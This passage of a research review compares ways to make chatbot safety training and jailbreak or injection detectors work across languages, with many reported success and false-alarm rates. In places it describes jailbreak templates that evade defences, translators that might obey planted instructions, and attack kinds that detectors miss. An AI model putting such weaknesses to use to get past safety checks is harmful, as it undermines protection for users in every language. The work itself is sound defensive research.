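The team suspects that maths ability fell mainly because the general instructions they mixed in partly overwrote the developers' more careful training, and that the safety data had little to do with it. When they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 on the safety data alone, its maths score stayed at 56%.

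Other methods differ widely in how much they reduce a model's general ability. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safe replies, its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had presumably begun to refuse the questions or answer in the wrong format. Their own method left the score unchanged, and MPO lowered it by 0.3 points.

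Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger model can make it easier to jailbreak. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in the data raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points, and filtering them out reduced the increase.

Each added language needs anywhere from 50 examples for Self-Defence and 100 pairs for MPO to thousands for the European and Singlish trials. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating replies for their experiment with GPT-4o at $650 for fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference pairs. Money is therefore not much of an obstacle if machines write the data, but people to check it are scarcer. Neuwinger's team had native or fluent speakers check prompts in 11 of its 60 languages, with 600 judgements in total.

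### Mixed text, unfamiliar attacks and shared errors

Gains seem to carry over to code-switching. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on CSRT, whose requests mix languages, although each training example was in a single language. MPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate from 18.1% to 1.6%, and DPO reduced it to 5.7%. On Gemma 2 9B, MPO reduced the rate from 4.8% to 1.9%, while DPO and ordinary fine-tuning raised it by about one percentage point.

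Jailbreak templates are harder to defend against. Self-Defence only reduced ChatGPT's unsafe rate outside English from 80.9% to 60.0% against the role-play template Deng and colleagues used. The training data from Neuwinger's team included requests written into jailbreak templates. This probably helps against similar templates but makes it harder to tell how the models would handle a new kind. All of these trials concern harmful requests from users, and none involves training a model to ignore instructions planted in an email or web page.

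Training and test data can also share translation errors. Suppose a translation model always uses the same stilted Swahili phrase for "break into". A chatbot trained on its translations may learn to refuse requests containing that phrase, and will then score well on a test translated by the same translation model. The chatbot may be no safer when Swahili speakers use the everyday phrase.

Neuwinger's results could have this problem because the same model wrote and translated the templates for both training and testing. The team also used tests from other sources, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of test for Llama 3.1 8B.

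| Test | Source | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, translated | Same process as the training data | 15.9% | 2.0% |
| WildGuard, translated | Same process as the training data | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| MultiJail | Human translators | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts | Separate toxicity benchmark | 4.4% | 6.1% |

The unsafe rate fell by 87% and 92% on the team's own tests and by 73% on MultiJail, so most of the improvement carried over to MultiJail's human translations. Training the models to refuse requests did not help on the last test, possibly because that test gives them text to continue.

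The benefit of the fine-tuning stage for Apertus 8B looks much less convincing on outside tests. The stage reduced the unsafe rate from 10.3% to 3.0% on the translated HarmBench requests, but the rate on MultiJail went from 2.1% to 2.3%. Apertus already gave so few unsafe replies on MultiJail that there was little room for improvement, but the results there show no sign that this stage made it safer.

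## Trials of multilingual classifiers and of translating before checking

Retraining a chatbot to refuse in more languages requires access to its weights, but anyone who runs a chatbot can change the checks around it. Researchers have tried three ways to make those checks work in languages other than English: training a classifier on many languages, translating each message into English before classifying it, and building detectors that respond to a text's meaning regardless of its language.

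### Guards trained mostly on translations

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained their guard, PolyGuard, on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million of these are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and each translation kept its original's label. GPT-4o labelled the other 0.43 million, which come from real conversations with chatbots.

To check the translations, three annotators labelled each of 50 items per language. The majority labels for the English and translated versions agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so translation rarely changed the label. The annotators agreed with each other at only 0.46, so many of the labels would be debatable in any language.

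The real conversations seem to be more useful per example than the translations. On outside multilingual tests, the main version of PolyGuard had an average F1 of 74.6% when trained on the translations alone, 74.6% on the much smaller set of conversations alone, and 74.9% on both. Removing the worst translations helped one of the two larger versions of PolyGuard and hurt the other.

Qwen3Guard's training relied more on text written by language models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes generating unsafe prompts together with harmless ones of similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team used models without it to generate those.

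They also needed examples of "controversial" content, so they split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one leaning towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". An operator can block such texts (strict mode) or let them through (loose mode). This choice affects the 8B version's F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, much more in some languages than in others.

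| Language | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1% | 74.8% |
| Spanish | 88.9% | 77.4% |
| Japanese | 91.3% | 53.9% |
| Arabic | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| Average of 30 others | 83.9% | 43.9% |

Switching to loose mode lowers the guard's score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the 30 other languages. The guard apparently detects problems in those languages, but with less confidence. Operators have a reason to prefer loose mode, since it scored 82.8% on ToxicChat, an English test, while strict mode scored 68.9%. An operator who chose loose mode for that reason would lose much of the protection in Arabic. Using strict mode only in the languages that need it might help, though it would cause more false alarms there.

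Training on translated data can also lead a guard to treat non-English text as a sign of harm, if most of the non-English examples are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) therefore uses each of 46 languages in both harmful and harmless examples, and includes harmless counterparts for every kind of harmful request. Its smaller model has an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and misses an average of 9.5% of harmful prompts. Those averages come from seven English test sets, so they don't show whether balancing the languages worked.

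Translated data can also reflect the wrong culture. *IndicGuard* used Google Translate to produce about 33,000 entries in each of ten languages. Its culturally specific material was first written in Hindi, so the Tamil version of that material is a translation of examples chosen for Hindi speakers.

### Thirteen languages standing in for a hundred

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra of the company Repello AI tried to avoid making training data for every language. They started with XLM-R, a model that turns text into lists of numbers and had already been trained on ordinary text in 100 languages.

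1. They machine-translated the MultiJail requests into all 100 languages.
2. They averaged XLM-R's numbers over all the requests in a language, which gave one point per language.
3. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the 100 points into eight groups of neighbours.
4. They picked one or two languages from each group, 13 in all: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
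5. They translated about 30,000 English training examples into the other twelve and fine-tuned XLM-R to label text as safe or unsafe.

Training a model in Hindi also helps to some extent in neighbouring languages. On six languages from the Indian group, a model trained only on Hindi had an average F1 of 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for one trained only on Chinese. On six from the East and Southeast Asian group, the Chinese-trained model led by less than a point. Hindi data also worked about as well as translated data in the target language. In Assamese, the Hindi-trained model scored 83.9% and an Assamese-trained one 84.7%, while in Sindhi the Hindi-trained model was half a point ahead of the Sindhi-trained one.

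These comparisons show that training a classifier on one language improves its performance in related languages. Showing that the clustering was necessary would also require a comparison with 13 widely spoken languages chosen without it.

### Languages left out of safety training

CREST was tested in 11 languages that its safety training did not include, among them Hausa, Pashto, Javanese and Sinhala. The larger version's average F1 ranged from 82.6% in Icelandic to 86.3% in Javanese, compared with 86.3% in English.

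CREST's results are less reassuring than they look, because F1 hides false alarms here. Some of the six test sets, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so flagging too much doesn't lower the score. JailbreakBench is evenly split between harmful and harmless requests, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%. CREST's larger version scored 78% there in English, 71% in Hausa and 69% in Thai. If it caught 80% of the harmful requests in Thai, it would also have flagged about half of the harmless ones.

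All of these tests are machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test collected without translation, the larger version of CREST scored 56.8%, compared with 75.7% for PolyGuard. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the weakness.

The evidence for PolyGuard is thinner. It caught 65% of the toxic texts in a Ukrainian test, although its training included no Ukrainian. In Thai, which its training included, it caught only 46% of toxic tweets. On RTP-LX, it scored 74.6% in Indonesian, another language it had not trained on, and at least 84.9% in each of the nine training languages with separate results. But Qwen3Guard, which had plenty of Indonesian training data, scored only 75.3% on the same Indonesian test, so that test is probably harder or worse labelled. Differences between test sets can outweigh the effect of leaving a language out of training.

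Qwen3Guard's results give a single average for 30 "other" languages, without separating any that had training data from any that had none. Most of its claimed coverage of 119 languages depends on what the underlying chat model had already learned.

### Translating into English first

An operator can also keep the classifier in English and translate all its input into English. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested this at Meta on toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages, including Russian and Amharic. The test provides little direct evidence about jailbreaks, but it avoids the circularity of judging a translation method on translated data, because people wrote and labelled all the posts.

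They compared several translation systems, combined with small English classifiers, against checks that read the original text.

| Translation was compared with | Languages where translation won |
|---|---|
| The best ready-made classifier trained on other data | 13 of 16 |
| One fixed multilingual classifier | 12 of 16 |
| The best classifier trained on the same kind of data | 3 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, in low-resource languages | 6 of 7 |

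The first comparison used the best combination for each language, chosen after the scores were known. This favoured translation, which had more combinations to choose from, but holding the classifier fixed changed the result by only one language.

The last row is the most relevant to low-resource languages. Llama 3.1 8B either judged the original post directly or translated it for an English classifier, and the classifier was more accurate in six of seven languages. Translating first also improved Llama's own judgements in six of the seven. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win at least six of seven comparisons by chance about one time in eight, and several of the Indian test sets come from the same source. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model, and a stronger one might not need the translation.

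Outperforming a weak judge also doesn't mean that translation works well. When Bell and colleagues compared translation with a fixed multilingual classifier, translation helped more in languages with more data and better translation systems. They warn that translation could raise average performance while widening the gap between languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* cites their study as showing that translation helps especially in low-resource languages, but this is true only of the comparison with the judge.

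For agents, the benefit was only partial in *MAPS*, where translating tasks back into English closed a little under half of the gap.

### What translation loses and what it costs

A translated check fails when the harm does not survive translation. Take again the imaginary classifier whose recall was 90% in English and 60% in Swahili, with 5% false positives in English. Suppose that 85% of harmful Swahili prompts still look harmful in translation and the rest now look harmless. Then

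recall after translation = 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 5% ≈ 77%

which is much better than 60%. The two methods break even when about 65% of the harmful prompts survive. Against a good Swahili classifier with 80% recall, the same translator would make things worse.

Slang, slurs and local taboos are the most likely to be lost in translation, because many have no English equivalent. Bell and colleagues also mention mixed languages, unusual spelling and deliberate disguise, all of which are common in abusive posts. A translator designed for one language in standard spelling may skip or misread anything else. Translation can also change a request's intent, as when a MultiJail request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it. When text is translated before an injection detector checks it, a translator that tidies up a planted instruction may remove the wording that would have revealed it, and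 a translator that is itself a chat model might follow the instruction.

Some translators refuse the job. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes declined to translate toxic posts, which left the classifier with an apology to inspect. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. It improved detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data, and could reduce accuracy in low-resource ones. (An operator could also treat a refusal to translate as a reason for a closer look.)

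Translating before checking also adds delay, because a translation model has to write the whole text out again, while a classifier processes it all at once and returns a label. A 1,000-word web page comes to about 1,200 English tokens, so a model that writes 100 tokens per second needs 12 seconds to translate it. An agent that reads ten such pages one after another would spend two minutes waiting for translations. Translating parts of a page in parallel shortens the wait, but the computing cost stays about the same. The operator would also have to translate the chatbot's replies before checking them, and using an outside translation service means sending it private messages.

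Translating before checking makes sense for short messages in languages that have a decent translator but no good classifier. Operators should skip it for English text, languages where a classifier has trained on similar material, and languages the translator handles badly. For mixed-language text, they could check both the original and the translation and block the message if either is flagged. This catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

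### Training a detector to ignore language

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built MLJailDe, a small detector designed to place jailbreaks with the same intent close together, whatever their language.

They had a language model translate 270 jailbreaks and 270 harmless prompts from English into each of ten languages, including Bengali, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. They kept a translation only if it still meant the same when translated back and still worked, which for a jailbreak meant that it still drew a harmful reply. The pass rates, calculated from the published totals, were about 73% for the harmless translations and only 36% for the jailbreaks.

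The detector turns each prompt *i* into a list of 128 numbers, *z*ᵢ, scaled to length one. Besides an ordinary classification loss, training minimises

*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) ]

- *P* is the set of other prompts in the batch with the same label as *i*, and *p* runs over them.
- *j* runs over all the other prompts in the batch.
- *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ is the cosine similarity of two prompts.
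- τ is set to 0.1 and magnifies differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains a Swahili jailbreak, an English jailbreak and a harmless Swahili prompt. If the Swahili jailbreak has a similarity of 0.5 to the English one and 0.8 to the harmless prompt, the similarities reflect language more than intent, and the loss is −log[e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e⁸)] ≈ 3.05. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to about 0.05.

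The test has 30 jailbreaks and 30 harmless prompts in each of 11 languages. The false-positive rates here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Plain translations | 98.5% | 5% |
| Filtered translations | 97.3% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the gain in recall comes from adding translations, and the filtering mainly reduces false positives. The last row also shows a better-than-average run. Over five runs, false positives averaged about 2% and F1 averaged 97.3%, barely above the 96.7% that plain translations achieved in one run. Performance also depended on when training stopped, with F1 on the test prompts falling from 98.5% after the eleventh pass through the data to 91.1% after the thirteenth.

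Jiang and colleagues tested MLJailDe on unseen languages by leaving one language at a time out of training. Recall was 100% in Urdu and Javanese, between 93% and 97% in seven others, and 83.3% in Burmese. Each language had 30 jailbreaks, so MLJailDe caught 25 and missed 5 in Burmese, where its true recall could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. In every language except Burmese, it raised no false alarms on the 30 harmless prompts, but by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. The test therefore can't show whether MLJailDe would meet an operator's requirement of a 1% false-alarm rate.

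MLJailDe may also have learned to recognise familiar openings. The test prompts average 1,526 tokens and it accepts at most 512, so it probably judged many of them on their first third. Unlike nine of the 14 rival detectors, it had also trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The rivals' results are still useful. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 detector caught only 53% of the jailbreaks, despite a multilingual AUC of .995 on Meta's own test. GPT-5, asked only whether each prompt was safe, caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. It took about 14 seconds per prompt, while MLJailDe checked 38 prompts per second.

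### Comparing prompts with a list of known attacks

A semantic codebook needs no training. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* builds one from 13,811 unsafe English prompts, using an existing multilingual model to turn each into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The same model converts each new message, in any language, and the detector flags the message if its highest cosine similarity to any stored prompt exceeds a threshold.

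They tested it in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate for the last three. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections and jailbreaks in standard forms | 91.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| Unused prompts from the codebook's own source | 25.6% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
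| Aegis 2.0, varied harmful requests | 3.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The type of attack matters far more than the language. The codebook catches most attacks that follow a standard form, even in translation, but misses almost all of the varied requests in Aegis, including those in English. Familiarity alone isn't enough for reliable detection. In the second row, the harmless prompts seem to resemble the attacks so closely that only a very high threshold keeps false alarms down.

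A classifier's ability to work regardless of language also depends on the model that turns the text into numbers. On the second test set, another popular model caught 24.4% of the attacks in English and 7.9% in Chinese. None of the four languages tested is low-resource, and such models have usually learned less about languages with little training text.

The paper also reports that the filter prevented 96% of successful attacks on that second test set, which cannot be true at a false-positive rate of 1%. In one of the Russian trials, only 8 of 500 harmful prompts got past the filter. A filter with 22% recall would have let through about 390, so the threshold must have been much lower. Elsewhere, the paper gives the full codebook's false-positive rates on this test set as 80% in English and 29% to 55% in the other languages.

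### How the three approaches compare

The figures come from different tests, so they show what evidence exists for each approach and cannot rank them.

| | Multilingual classifiers | Translation, then an English classifier | Detectors meant to ignore language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages covered | 17 for PolyGuard, 100 claimed for CREST, 119 for Qwen3Guard | Any with a usable translator; 17 tested | 11 for MLJailDe; 4 tested for the codebook |
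| Evidence on unseen languages | CREST has an F1 of 83–86% in 11, all on machine translations | The classifier needs no data in them, but poor translation reduces the benefit | MLJailDe has a recall of 83–100% in 10, with 30 jailbreaks each; none in low-resource languages for the codebook |
| False positives | Rarely published by language; CREST's may be high in Thai | Depend on the English classifier and its threshold | About 2% for MLJailDe on familiar material; 1% for the codebook only if it misses most unfamiliar attacks |
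| Cost | Translating the training data once, then one check per message | A translation of every message, with the delay that brings | Little computing; MLJailDe trained in 29 minutes |
| Main weakness | Training and test data share translation errors | Loses slang, mixed text and sometimes intent | Recognises known forms of attack better than new ones |
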